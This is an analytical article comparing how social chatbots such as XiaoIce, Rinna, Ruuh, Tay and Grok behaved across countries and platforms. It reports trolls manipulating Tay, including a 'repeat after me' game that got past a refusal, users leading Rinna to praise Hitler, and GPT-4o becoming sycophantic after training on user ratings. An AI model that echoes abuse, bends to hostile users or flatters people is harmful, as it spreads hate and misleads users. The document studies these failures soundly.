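# Why the same chatbot design behaves differently across countries, platforms and user populations

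## What counts as the same chatbot, and how users can change what it says

Microsoft released the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014, and within two years about 40 million people were using it, according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). In March 2016 the company released a related chatbot, Tay, on Twitter in the United States, and took it offline within a day after it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. How much of such a difference comes from the users, how much from the platform and the law, and how much from the system itself?

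Both programs are social chatbots, built by their developer for open-ended conversation and company rather than for completing tasks. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, point out that a personal assistant should finish its job and end the conversation quickly, while a social chatbot should keep the conversation going. They measure a social chatbot's success in conversation-turns per session. Because the conversation is open-ended, users largely choose the subject. A flight-booking program receives much the same requests in Seoul and in Chicago, but what people type to a social chatbot varies with the market. A market here means one country or language community, together with the platform and rules under which a developer offers a chatbot there.

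### Three senses of "same design"

Two chatbots can be "the same" in three senses, from loosest to strictest. Chatbots with a *shared architecture* have the same components in the same arrangement, but the developer has filled them with different data. Chatbots with *shared weights* use the same trained model under different instructions in each market. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets inside a model. The instructions are usually a block of text that the developer places before every conversation to set the persona, the tone and the topics to avoid. An *identical system* has the same weights and the same instructions everywhere. Users and their surroundings are the first explanation to consider for differences in output only when the system is identical, and even then the model may perform worse in one language than in another.

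XiaoIce and its sister chatbots share an architecture. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that Microsoft shipped to five countries under different names, with different personas for different regions. The evidence that Tay shared this architecture is weaker. The paper lists the United States as a launch region only from August 2016, five months after Tay went offline, so its account of the architecture does not cover Tay. Zo, Microsoft's replacement for Tay, fits the timetable better. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot from a different company, was a similar kind of product rather than the same system.

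Zhou and colleagues note that Replika, an American companion app, resembles XiaoIce in design. Comparing Replika's own users is more useful, since one app serves many countries, though outsiders cannot check which weights and instructions were used for a given person. BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta, comes closest to being an identical system for all its users. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes its release on a public website for adults in the United States, in English only, so it supports comparisons between users but not between countries. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in many countries on the platform X, presumably with shared weights at any given moment and restrictions that vary from place to place. Comment Robert, an automated commenter on the Chinese platform Weibo, is a separate system, but like Grok it posts its replies where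 other users can read them.

### Retrieval and generation

The older systems in this group produced their replies in two ways. A retrieval-based chatbot searches a database for the messages closest to the user's and returns a stored reply that once followed one of them. A generative chatbot composes its reply word by word, using the conversation so far to compute how probable each possible next word is.

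XiaoIce did both, and a ranking program chose among the candidate replies. Zhou and colleagues combined the two methods because retrieval gave good replies on popular topics, and the generator covered topics for which the database held nothing suitable. Three judges scored replies from 0 (irrelevant, or likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to drive it on). Retrieval alone averaged 0.87, the neural generator alone 0.40, and the combination 1.09.

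The choice between retrieving and generating replies also matters for safety. A developer can remove inappropriate content and personal details from a database before release, as Microsoft's engineers did, but a generator can produce a sentence that nobody has written or checked. Cleaning can't prevent every offensive reply, however. Zhou and colleagues concede that even a plain "Yes" can offend if it answers the wrong question. A database can also grow through use. By 2018, XiaoIce retrieved 70% of its replies from its own past conversations, so earlier exchanges with users could directly shape later replies. Newer chatbots use retrieval differently. BlenderBot 3, for example, searches the internet and passes the results to a generator, which writes the reply.

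### Four routes to different behaviour

**Elicited behaviour** is output that users draw from a system whose parameters and stored data do not change. Shuster and colleagues planned to train BlenderBot 3 in large successive batches and did not update the model during conversations. Between batches, abusive and friendly users were therefore writing to the same weights, so if an abusive user received worse replies, that user's messages had drawn them out. BlenderBot 3 also stored short summaries of what a user had told it, such as the colour of a cat. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that such memory can carry a mistaken assumption from one session into the next. A reply that depends on these summaries is not strictly elicited, but the stored data affects only that user's conversations rather than the whole market.

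**Learned behaviour** is output that changes because user messages or ratings have entered the system's data or training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. The updated model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that ratings can favour agreeable replies and that, together with other changes, they had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. When all markets use one model, such a change reaches them all at once. Learned behaviour can differ between markets only if the developer keeps separate models or databases for them, as it must for a retrieval chatbot in Japanese and another in Chinese.

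Users can still influence a chatbot through its training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examines Microsoft's privacy policy, which lists data from its assistant Copilot among the material for AI training. Microsoft also advertised Tay as a chatbot that would learn, and Fortune (2016) reported that it was supposed to get smarter with conversation and tailor its speech to individuals. This does not establish that Tay learned its worst messages rather than being prompted to produce them.

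**Localisation** covers the changes a developer makes for a market, such as a new persona, new training data or new topic limits. OpenAI has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that adapts a global model to local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and it requires ChatGPT to tell the user when it omits something for legal reasons. XiaoIce's regional personas differed in more than tone.

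The **moderation regime** is the set of platform rules, filters and laws that determine what a chatbot and its users may say. In January 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised pictures of women and children, X blocked images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked the chatbot altogether (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The same request could therefore succeed in one country and fail in another with no change to the model.

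### The rate of harmful output

Suppose an observer could sort all of a chatbot's conversations in one market into kinds, such as ordinary, intimate and hostile. The shares of these kinds make up the market's user mix. Within each kind, some fraction of the conversations contains a harmful reply. The overall rate of harmful output is

R = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ

where s₁ is the share of the first kind among all conversations, h₁ is the harm rate within that kind, and so on for the n kinds. The figures below are invented, but they illustrate how far the user mix can move the total while the system stays identical.

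| Kind of conversation | Harm rate within the kind | Share in market A | Share in market B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 95% | 80% |
| Intimate | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Hostile | 10% | 1% | 15% |
| **Overall rate R** | | **0.235%** | **1.63%** |

Market B has seven times the harmful output of market A, and nearly all of the excess comes from hostile conversations. Elicited behaviour can differ in this way even when only the share of each type of conversation differs. Localisation is meant to change the harm rates. A moderation regime can change both the rates and the shares, because a filter lowers the harm rate within hostile conversations, while a rule that closes abusive accounts lowers the share of conversations that are hostile. However, the formula depends on categories that mean the same thing in each country. If "hostile" means teasing in one country and a coordinated attack in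 another, a difference between users will look like a difference in the system's harm rate.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It starts from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It then uses OpenAI's own tests to estimate that about 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, falling to 8% in the last three months of that year. On these assumptions, the number of such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number with an undesired reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, even though the harm rate for these conversations fell from 60% to about a third. The totals are rough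 because OpenAI's tests used deliberately "challenging" conversations and the paper applies ChatGPT's figures to its competitors as well.

The formula treats shares and harm rates as separate quantities, but when a chatbot learns from its users, the current user mix affects later harm rates. Two markets could start with identical systems and have different ones after a year of training on their own users. The difference would have started with the users but would now be in the weights, so anyone testing the two systems would wrongly conclude that the users had played no part in it.

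Models can also alter the data on which developers later train them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this effect, describes a loop in which a population's share of the data shrinks with each round of training and in extreme cases disappears. A chatbot that drives away one group of users could lose their messages in this way, and its next version would fit the users who stayed. Developers can weaken these effects. Shuster and colleagues, who cite Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, developed training methods meant to withstand such users.

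### Why incidents alone cannot settle the question

XiaoIce and Tay differed in country, language, platform, persona and launch year. Peter Bright, a technology journalist quoted in a 2016 commentary from Santa Clara University, found it tempting to credit Chinese censorship for XiaoIce's politeness. Censors delete offending messages, and users restrain themselves for fear of losing their accounts. This explanation is plausible, and in the formula's terms it is mainly a claim about shares. But a carefully cleaned database would also have kept XiaoIce polite, and one pair of launches isn't enough to separate the two explanations. A fair test would swap the two systems and keep everything else the same, but developers have little reason to run one.

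Public failures are also easier to see than private ones. Tay posted on Twitter, where anyone could copy and share its messages. Li and colleagues observe that a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a gradual change in a user's confidence or dependence may leave no comparable record. In a private companion app, even a dangerous answer may stay on one person's phone.

Harms that become known may still not reach an incident database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database must pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. A shocking reply from an American chatbot easily meets these conditions if it spreads on social media. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection made up mainly of news reports, takes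 its media reports almost exclusively from English-language outlets. They regard such collections as a record of reporting behaviour more than of how often harm occurs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that these collections overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

The number of reported incidents can be far lower than the number of harmful replies. In studying self-harm in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, compared with their estimate of millions of conversations with an undesired reply. The two figures measure different things, since most of the reports concerned actual physical harm, which is much rarer than a bad reply. Still, a lack of reported incidents for a chatbot that people use privately in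 Chinese or Korean is weak evidence of a low harm rate. A scandal on Twitter or X proves that a chatbot produced harmful output, but not how often it does so.

Conversation logs would show how often users change what a chatbot says, but few companies publish them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, relied on transcripts donated by users for its data from commercial platforms. After filtering, 47 transcripts from Replika and 98 from Character.AI remained, and the study treats the contrasts it found as differences between datasets and settings, not as properties of the platforms alone. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also had to ask users for their chats. It calls for companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which no one reported harm. Meta was more open with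 BlenderBot 3. Shuster and colleagues released the model's weights and planned to publish the public's conversations with it.

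## XiaoIce in China and its sister chatbots in Asia

Microsoft's engineers have described XiaoIce component by component, so readers can trace where users could change its replies and where the company made choices for a particular market. Zhou and colleagues describe the sixth generation, which Microsoft released in July 2018. The best-known problems with XiaoIce and its Japanese sister, Rinna, date from 2014 to 2017, when parts of this design did not yet exist. Microsoft added the neural generator in the fifth generation, in August 2017, and the empathy module in the sixth.

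### From message to reply

A user's message first reaches the *dialogue manager*, which keeps track of the conversation and selects the component that will answer. Its working memory is empty at the start of each session, then stores both sides' messages, the people and things they mention, and labels for mood and topic. The manager sends ordinary text to Core Chat, which handles open conversation, and photographs to a component that comments on images. Certain words or circumstances trigger one of 230 "skills". These range from weather reports to a routine called "Comforting me for 33 Days", which starts when a classifier detects extremely negative feeling.

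The dialogue manager also changes the subject when a conversation stalls. Typical signs are a reply that just repeats the user's words, or a user who answers only "OK" or "I see". The manager then picks a new topic, preferring one that is fresh, popular, related to the conversation and close to the user's interests. In a one-month trial, this feature added 0.5 turns to the average Core Chat session.

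The *empathy module* processes each user message in three steps. It first rewrites the message so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer being discussed. It then lists what it can infer about the user, such as topic, intention, mood and opinion, and adds age, gender and occupation if the user has a profile. Finally, it makes a matching list for the reply, with the mood and opinion to express and XiaoIce's own fictional age, gender and interests.

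Core Chat collects candidate replies from three places. Up to 400 come from the *paired database*, which holds messages with the replies they received. The *neural generator* writes up to 20 more. A database of single sentences from public lectures and news articles supplies up to another 400. To search this database, the system adds related topics to the user's own, so a question about Beijing also brings up sentences about the Great Wall.

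The neural generator represents the user's list as a vector e₁ and the list for XiaoIce's reply as a vector e₂, and merges them:

v = σ(W₁e₁ + W₂e₂)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that training sets, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The merged vector v then enters the calculation of every word. For a reply R made up of the words r₁ to rₙ, the probability is

p(R) = p(r₁) × p(r₂ | r₁) × … × p(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

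where every factor also depends on v and on the user's rewritten message. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers from the same weights. Microsoft's researchers tried a generator of this kind on the scripts of American sitcoms. Asked "Do you love me?", it addressed one character by name and told another that it wanted to marry them.

A *ranker* then scores each candidate on how well it fits the message, the conversation so far and the persona. For a retrieved reply, it also compares the stored message with the new one. The system picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold, so XiaoIce can answer the same message differently each time, and a screenshot of one reply is weak evidence of its usual answer.

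If no candidate passes, or if the user's message contains improper content, XiaoIce gives an *editorial reply*, such as "let us talk about something else", which Microsoft's staff wrote in advance. A blocklist would fit most naturally at this step, but Zhou and colleagues do not publish a list of forbidden topics.

### What the turn count rewards

Microsoft optimised XiaoIce for expected conversation-turns per session (CPS), averaged across millions of users over one to six months. The long period discourages tactics that lengthen conversations only in the short term. For example, a chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly asking users what they mean, but few users return to one that does this.

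| Generation | Launch | Markets | Average CPS | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | China | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | China | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | China, Japan | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | China, Japan, US | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 23 | 660 million |

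Zhou and colleagues define "active users" as subscribers, so their total may include people who never wrote a message. Shum and colleagues, also writing in 2018, reported just over 100 million unique users.

Under this target, a reply is good if the user keeps writing, whatever the reply contains, so trading insults raises the average number of turns as much as trading confidences. Zhou and colleagues reproduce a long conversation in which the user begins by calling XiaoIce stupid and later calls it a liar. XiaoIce answers "I am a kind liar", and the user eventually writes of falling in love with it. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success, and the teasing in that conversation seems friendly. But if many users in a market were trying to provoke the chatbot, the same target would favour replies that kept them entertained. The turn count penalises an offensive reply only if it drives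 the user away. To guard against such replies, Microsoft relied on the cleaned databases, the persona and the editorial replies.

Microsoft's target of long conversations can also reward dependence. The longest text session that Microsoft found in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. Zhou and colleagues warn that users might become addicted to a companion whose personality is more perfect than any human's. They describe a 30-minute timeout that forces people to take breaks, and suggest that XiaoIce could tell a user to go to bed at two in the morning.

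### How past conversations become replies

Soon after the launch, Microsoft began storing exchanges between XiaoIce and its users. By May 2018 it had collected more than 30 billion pairs, the source of the 70% of replies mentioned earlier. Microsoft also trained the neural generator on these pairs, so what XiaoIce learned from users' conversations could influence the sentences it composed as well as those it retrieved.

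Users also influenced the chatbot in smaller ways. The topic manager favoured subjects that users had accepted before. To train the image component, the system automatically rated comments by how often users followed them up. Microsoft tested new features on some users and judged them largely by session length and the number of active users.

The system filtered conversations before adding them to the database. It labelled each pair with the empathy module and kept only those with an empathetic reply that fitted the persona. It also removed personal details, inappropriate content and spelling mistakes. Slurs typed by a user would therefore have entered the database only if the filter missed them. Zhou and colleagues give no error rate for the filter, but even a very low one would matter at this scale. If the filter wrongly passed one pair in a million, 30 billion pairs would leave 30,000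 bad ones in the database.

Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether XiaoIce reused only its own past replies or also those of users. If the database kept only XiaoIce's replies, users could influence which old sentences it reused but could hardly add new ones. If it also kept users' replies, their words could reappear in conversations with strangers. In either case, repeated filtering would favour exchanges that matched the persona, and XiaoIce would then reuse them. Learning from users could therefore make a chatbot more like the character its developer had designed and less like its average user.

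Shum and colleagues describe another limit on users' influence. At each turn, a social chatbot can rank candidate responses higher if they are closer to a chosen set of topics, gradually steering the conversation towards those topics. They present this as a way to reach a "positive, desired topic", but it would also make it harder for a hostile user to keep the chatbot on a subject.

### A persona for each region

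Microsoft's team designed the regional personas partly by analysing human conversations on a large scale, according to Zhou and colleagues. For WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, the team collected the conversations of millions of people. They labelled each person as having a "desired" persona or not, based on whether the conversations contained inappropriate requests, swearing or bullying. Most of the people with the desired persona were young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny.

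This persona determined which conversation pairs entered the database and which candidate replies ranked highest, so the manners of a selected group of Chinese users affected XiaoIce's replies at several stages. This makes it harder to claim that XiaoIce mirrored Chinese users in general, because Microsoft had deliberately excluded the conversations of people who swore or bullied.

The conversation data and suggested topics also varied. The topic manager took new subjects from popular discussions on Douban, a book and film review site, in China and on Instagram in the United States. If a Chinese user and an American user both typed "OK" when a conversation flagged, the chatbot could therefore raise different subjects, even though the topic manager worked the same way in both countries. Shum and colleagues add that replies should meet "universal and local ethical standards", but they do not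 specify the local standards.

### Removal and filtering in China

*Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (Global Voices, 2014) reports that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, expelled XiaoIce six days after its launch. This was the chatbot's first removal. (Xiaobing is another spelling of XiaoIce's Chinese name.) Tencent claimed that the chatbot automatically collected birthdays, phone numbers and addresses. Microsoft denied this and accused Tencent of the "brutal murder" of an "innocent girl". The dispute was about personal data, so the removal provides little evidence about what XiaoIce said.

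Later that June, Microsoft relaunched XiaoIce on Weibo, a public platform similar to Twitter, where its replies were sometimes rude. When a user asked about Tencent's founder, XiaoIce answered with a well-known Chinese pun on an obscenity. It also flooded other people's posts with comments. After the head of the IT company 360 complained about the chatbot's flirting and nonsense, XiaoIce wrote about a third of the more than 64,000 comments under the complaint. Microsoft had announced that XiaoIce would answer only followers who tagged it, and no faster than a person could, but these limits did not stop the comments because people kept tagging it. The chatbot was working as intended, and its users and Weibo's tagging system multiplied its output.

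When a Global Voices reporter asked XiaoIce to name China's recent leaders or its Nobel Peace Prize laureate, it replied that it had no idea and did not want to hear about such things. The reply could have come from a political filter or could just have been a fallback for questions that the database could not answer.

CNNMoney and China Digital Times found that XiaoIce avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and a mocking nickname for President Xi Jinping. To a message containing the words "topple the Communist Party", it replied, "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab". It was also evasive about Donald Trump, then president-elect of the United States. In November 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) reported Microsoft's confirmation that it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics". The company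 did not name the topics or say whether they were political.

The filter did not protect every version. In March 2017 Tencent added two chatbots to QQ, its other large messaging service, and at the start of August it took both offline. XiaoBing came from Microsoft and BabyQ from the Beijing company Turing Robot. *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (Reuters, 2017) describes a screenshot in which XiaoBing told users that its dream was to go to America. The remark was awkward because Xi had made the "China Dream" a slogan for strengthening the nation (Liu, *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*). According to posts circulating online, BabyQ answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Another image, which Reuters could not verify, showed BabyQ calling the political system corrupt and useless.

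XiaoIce also failed in public, but by a different standard from the one that ended Tay. An American reader would find nothing harmful in a chatbot saying it wants to visit America, but in China that answer was enough to cause trouble. Anyone comparing failure rates between the two countries would first have to decide whose definition of failure to use. Tencent confirmed the removals and said the chatbots would "undergo adjustments", but declined to give reasons. Liu could not establish whether the company was censoring itself or obeying a government order.

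Users helped to produce these answers. BBC Monitoring, in *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (2017), cites reports that the QQ chatbots had not been programmed for difficult political exchanges and had become a target for mischievous users. Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, compares the case with Tay and notes the general risk that chatbots learn from their users. But no one has shown that QQ's users taught XiaoBing its answer. The removals came at about the time of the fifth generation, so the QQ version probably still relied on retrieval. If so, XiaoBing may have answered a question about dreams by retrieving a sentence about America that someone had written online years earlier. The sentence contained no single word that a blocklist would have flagged.

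The best evidence that the filter mattered comes from another version of the same chatbot. On the Friday after the removals, Reuters found that a version of XiaoBing on WeChat still worked and deflected political questions by saying it was "too young to understand". When Reuters asked about Taiwan, it replied, "What are your dark intentions?" The two versions had the same developer and country, and their platforms had the same owner, so different topic limits are a likely explanation for their different behavior. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Reuters tested the WeChat version after the scandal, when Microsoft had good reason to tighten its limits.

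### Rinna in Japan

Rinna is the closest comparison with XiaoIce outside China. It began on LINE, a Japanese messaging service, at the end of July 2015, with a schoolgirl persona. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, describe XiaoIce, Rinna, Ruuh in India and Zo in North America as "siblings" built on the same technology, and treat Tay separately.

The Japan Times (2015) reported that more than 280,000 people added Rinna as a friend within about a week, and described its smitten users as young men. One wrote that it felt like having a girlfriend, and another that he was no longer lonely. Early use in Japan thus resembled one of XiaoIce's main uses in China, companionship, although neither the company nor the press counted how many conversations were of this kind.

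Rinna spoke in schoolgirl slang with many emoji. Ken Sano, a Microsoft manager, told The Japan Times (2015) that the persona was partly a response to the technology's limits, because when a high-school girl ignores a question and says something strange, "you forgive it". People would not forgive a company's official account for doing the same. Localisation can therefore change both a chatbot's replies and which replies people regard as failures.

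The slang also caused technical problems. In *Labeling the Phrases of a Conversational Agent with a Unique Personalized Vocabulary* (2020), Microsoft researchers compared automatic and manual ways of sorting Rinna's phrases by meaning, to choose gestures for a robot. Rinna's unusual vocabulary caused several kinds of errors in the automatic sorting. The study did not test safety filters, but a filter trained on standard Japanese could have similar trouble.

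In March 2016, Tay's collapse changed what some people asked Rinna. Kotaku reported that Rinna had been chatting about anime on Twitter and LINE until news of Tay reached Japan. Within a day, Twitter users were asking it about Hitler. When one told it to praise Hitler, Rinna replied that it loved him. It also agreed when users asked whether it respected him or thought he was a god. But when someone asked whether it hated Hitler, it answered, "I hate Hitler as well."

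These exchanges are unusually informative because the questions changed within a day while the country, language and platform stayed the same, and there is no sign that Microsoft altered the system in that time. Rinna also agreed with opposite opinions, which suggests that the wording of the questions determined its answers. A retrieval system can easily behave this way because its stored replies come from people, who often agree with each other. Rinna could evidently give offensive answers when users tried to get them, and its earlier good reputation may have been largely due to users seldom trying.

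SoraNews24 drew a different lesson that week, joking that America and Japan had each got the chatbot it deserved. It called Rinna "more or less the same artificial intelligence" as Tay and credited its users with turning it into an anime fan with hay fever. Kotaku's exchanges support part of this explanation, since Japanese users seem to have asked for less offensive material at first, but that doesn't mean Rinna absorbed a national character. Rinna had also been running for almost eight months, and its makers had given it a schoolgirl's voice from the start.

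Another incident, in October 2016, was probably staged. Rinna's blog turned dark, and in the end Rinna wrote that it hated everyone and wanted to disappear. Brown, in *Microsoft Japan's A.I. Teenage Chatbot Grows Depressed*, grouped this with Microsoft's earlier chatbot failures. But the blog had the same name as a television series of strange tales in which Rinna was about to appear, and Shum and colleagues list that appearance among Rinna's successes. Someone counting incidents from headlines could easily record a publicity stunt as a malfunction.

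### Ruuh in India and Rinna in Indonesia

Ruuh, which Microsoft's Indian team ran on Facebook Messenger, is better documented than the Indonesian chatbot. *Ruuh* (Damani, Raviprakash and colleagues, 2018) describes a retrieval system that searched an index of tweets and their replies. A neural network compared the candidates with the user's message, and a ranker trained on three-turn Twitter conversations chose one. This resembles the retrieval half of XiaoIce, but the paper describes no neural generator for text replies, and the data came from Twitter, a public platform where strangers argue.

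Damani and colleagues gave abuse more prominence than Zhou and colleagues did, writing that users often provoke such chatbots to get inappropriate or controversial replies. Ruuh used a neural network to detect offensive messages and avoided topics that the team considered controversial. Detection was difficult because users misspelled abusive words in many ways and some harmless messages contained song titles with offensive words. The system also had to understand messages that mixed languages. A blocklist made for another market would not solve these problems. Ruuh had talked with more than 2 million people by 2018, but Damani and colleagues do not report how many of them were abusive or how often the detector failed.

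In Indonesia, Microsoft used the name Rinna again but changed the character. Gizmologi describes the Indonesian Rinna as a teenage girl born in the country who could play Othello and a traditional local word game. Like its Japanese namesake, it ran on LINE. The description is evidence that Microsoft localised the chatbot, but it doesn't cover safety.

### Figures for individual countries

The average of 23 turns per session is not enough to conclude that XiaoIce's sisters were equally engaging. Zhou and colleagues list the markets for each generation but don't give a separate average for each market. Shum and colleagues report the same figure for China alone. Zhou and colleagues' later table may have repeated the Chinese average, or China may have supplied so many of the sessions that the other countries barely affected the average. As a hypothetical example, if China supplied 95% of sessions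 and averaged 23 turns, the other markets could average only 14 and the combined figure would still round to 23.

The two Microsoft papers report only one measure for several countries, the longest single text session, which reached 7,151 turns in China, 2,418 in Japan and 2,791 in the United States. Each figure describes one very persistent user, and a country with more users is more likely to have one. None of the papers on XiaoIce, Rinna or Ruuh gives a rate of harmful or politically unwelcome replies for any country, so they don't establish whether XiaoIce was safer than its sisters.

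### After Microsoft

XiaoIce's relations with Tencent remained uneasy. According to Moegirlpedia, a volunteer-edited Chinese encyclopedia, XiaoIce's WeChat mini-program was suspended on 27 June 2019 and its official account was blocked on 1 July. The encyclopedia gives no reason for either. The chatbot returned to WeChat in September 2021.

By then XiaoIce no longer belonged to Microsoft. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) reported that Microsoft would move XiaoIce into a separate Chinese company, keep a small share and cut the staff by two thirds. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who co-wrote both papers on XiaoIce's design, would lead the company. The Japanese Rinna business also became independent.

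The new company continued to sell companionship. Chen (2021) described Melissa, a 26-year-old human resources manager in Beijing, who turned to a virtual boyfriend from XiaoIce after a break-up and thought therapy was expensive and not necessarily effective. Chen reported that XiaoIce had 660 million users worldwide, the same total Microsoft had published three years earlier, so the number was probably not a new count. In 2023 the company introduced "GPT Clones", chatbots that imitated celebrities and ordinary people, and charged for more complex replies and voice messages.

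XiaoIce's main app, X Eva, has since closed, and most of the founding team had left by 2026. The removals and filters of 2014 to 2019 all came before China had rules specifically for companion chatbots.

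## Tay and Zo, two versions for the United States

Microsoft launched Tay in the United States on 23 March 2016, when XiaoIce had been running for almost two years. It built Tay to entertain people aged 18 to 24. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice president in the company's research division, explained in a Microsoft statement that XiaoIce's success had made the company wonder whether a similar chatbot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment".

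The launch was therefore an experiment in moving a chatbot from one market to another. But Microsoft mainly wanted to know whether Americans would enjoy Tay, and its tests before release had the same emphasis. Lee wrote that the company had implemented "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". He did not say how many people had tested Tay or how many of them had tried to make it misbehave. Such tests mostly measure the harm rate in ordinary conversations, because people who join a company's study seldom behave like anonymous strangers on Twitter. A chatbot can therefore do well in the study while its harm rate in hostile conversations remains unknown.

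Tay's data and persona were new. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. Its persona was a flippant 19-year-old American woman who wrote in slang and emoji. Lee did not explain how much of XiaoIce's software Tay reused.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

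Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016. People could write to it publicly or by direct message on Twitter, and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to IEEE Spectrum, the first few hours were harmless banter and bad jokes. Then someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and urged readers to flood the chatbot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users of a similar board, 8chan, joined in.

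Tay was soon denying the Holocaust and calling for genocide. When one user prompted it, Tay also insulted Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Quinn posted a screenshot and wrote, "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me".

Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets, and they may also have changed some of Tay's answers while it was running. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that Tay began sending nearly identical replies about Gamergate, such as "Gamer Gate sux," after users had pressed it to support Gamergate.

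About sixteen hours after the launch, Tay tweeted that it needed sleep, and Microsoft took it offline. By then, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), it had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. It first called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns", some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected how some people were talking to it (statement reproduced in Snopes, 2016). It later blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On the Friday, Lee wrote of a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft's first explanation thus suggested learned behaviour and its later ones suggested elicited behaviour, but it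 published no evidence for either.

On 30 March Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on while working on it. Tay tweeted that it was smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Each tweet mentioned Tay's own username, so the messages appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Twitter's handling of mentions multiplied the effect of a software fault, much as Weibo's tagging system had multiplied XiaoIce's comments in 2014.

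### Repeated text and Tay's own replies

Many of Tay's worst tweets repeated users' words. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, but it posted the remark after the user started a "repeat after me" game. Alex Kantrowitz, the reporter, explained in NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016) that Microsoft had programmed this game into Tay and that users turned to it when their other attempts failed. In another game, Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Users sent pictures of Hitler, and Tay captioned at least one of them "swag alert".

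The cause of these tweets is fairly clear. Users wrote the slurs, and Microsoft had given Tay a function that published users' words under its name. Any program that echoes text would have posted the same slurs, regardless of its training data or ability to learn.

Other replies are harder to explain because the users had not asked Tay to repeat anything. When someone asked on Twitter whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". In another conversation, it gave two completely different opinions of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity. When a reporter from MIT Technology Review teased Tay for failing to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, it replied with a crude sentence accusing Swift of rape.

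IEEE Spectrum treats the Gervais reply as something Tay picked up from its attackers and then produced unprompted. That is possible, but people had been linking Hitler with atheism in online arguments long before Tay, so all or part of the reply could also have come from the public data Microsoft collected before the launch. MIT Technology Review blamed a training set full of nasty tweets. Its reporter wrote to Tay on the first day but does not say at what hour, so the reply about Swift could have come before or after the 4chan post.

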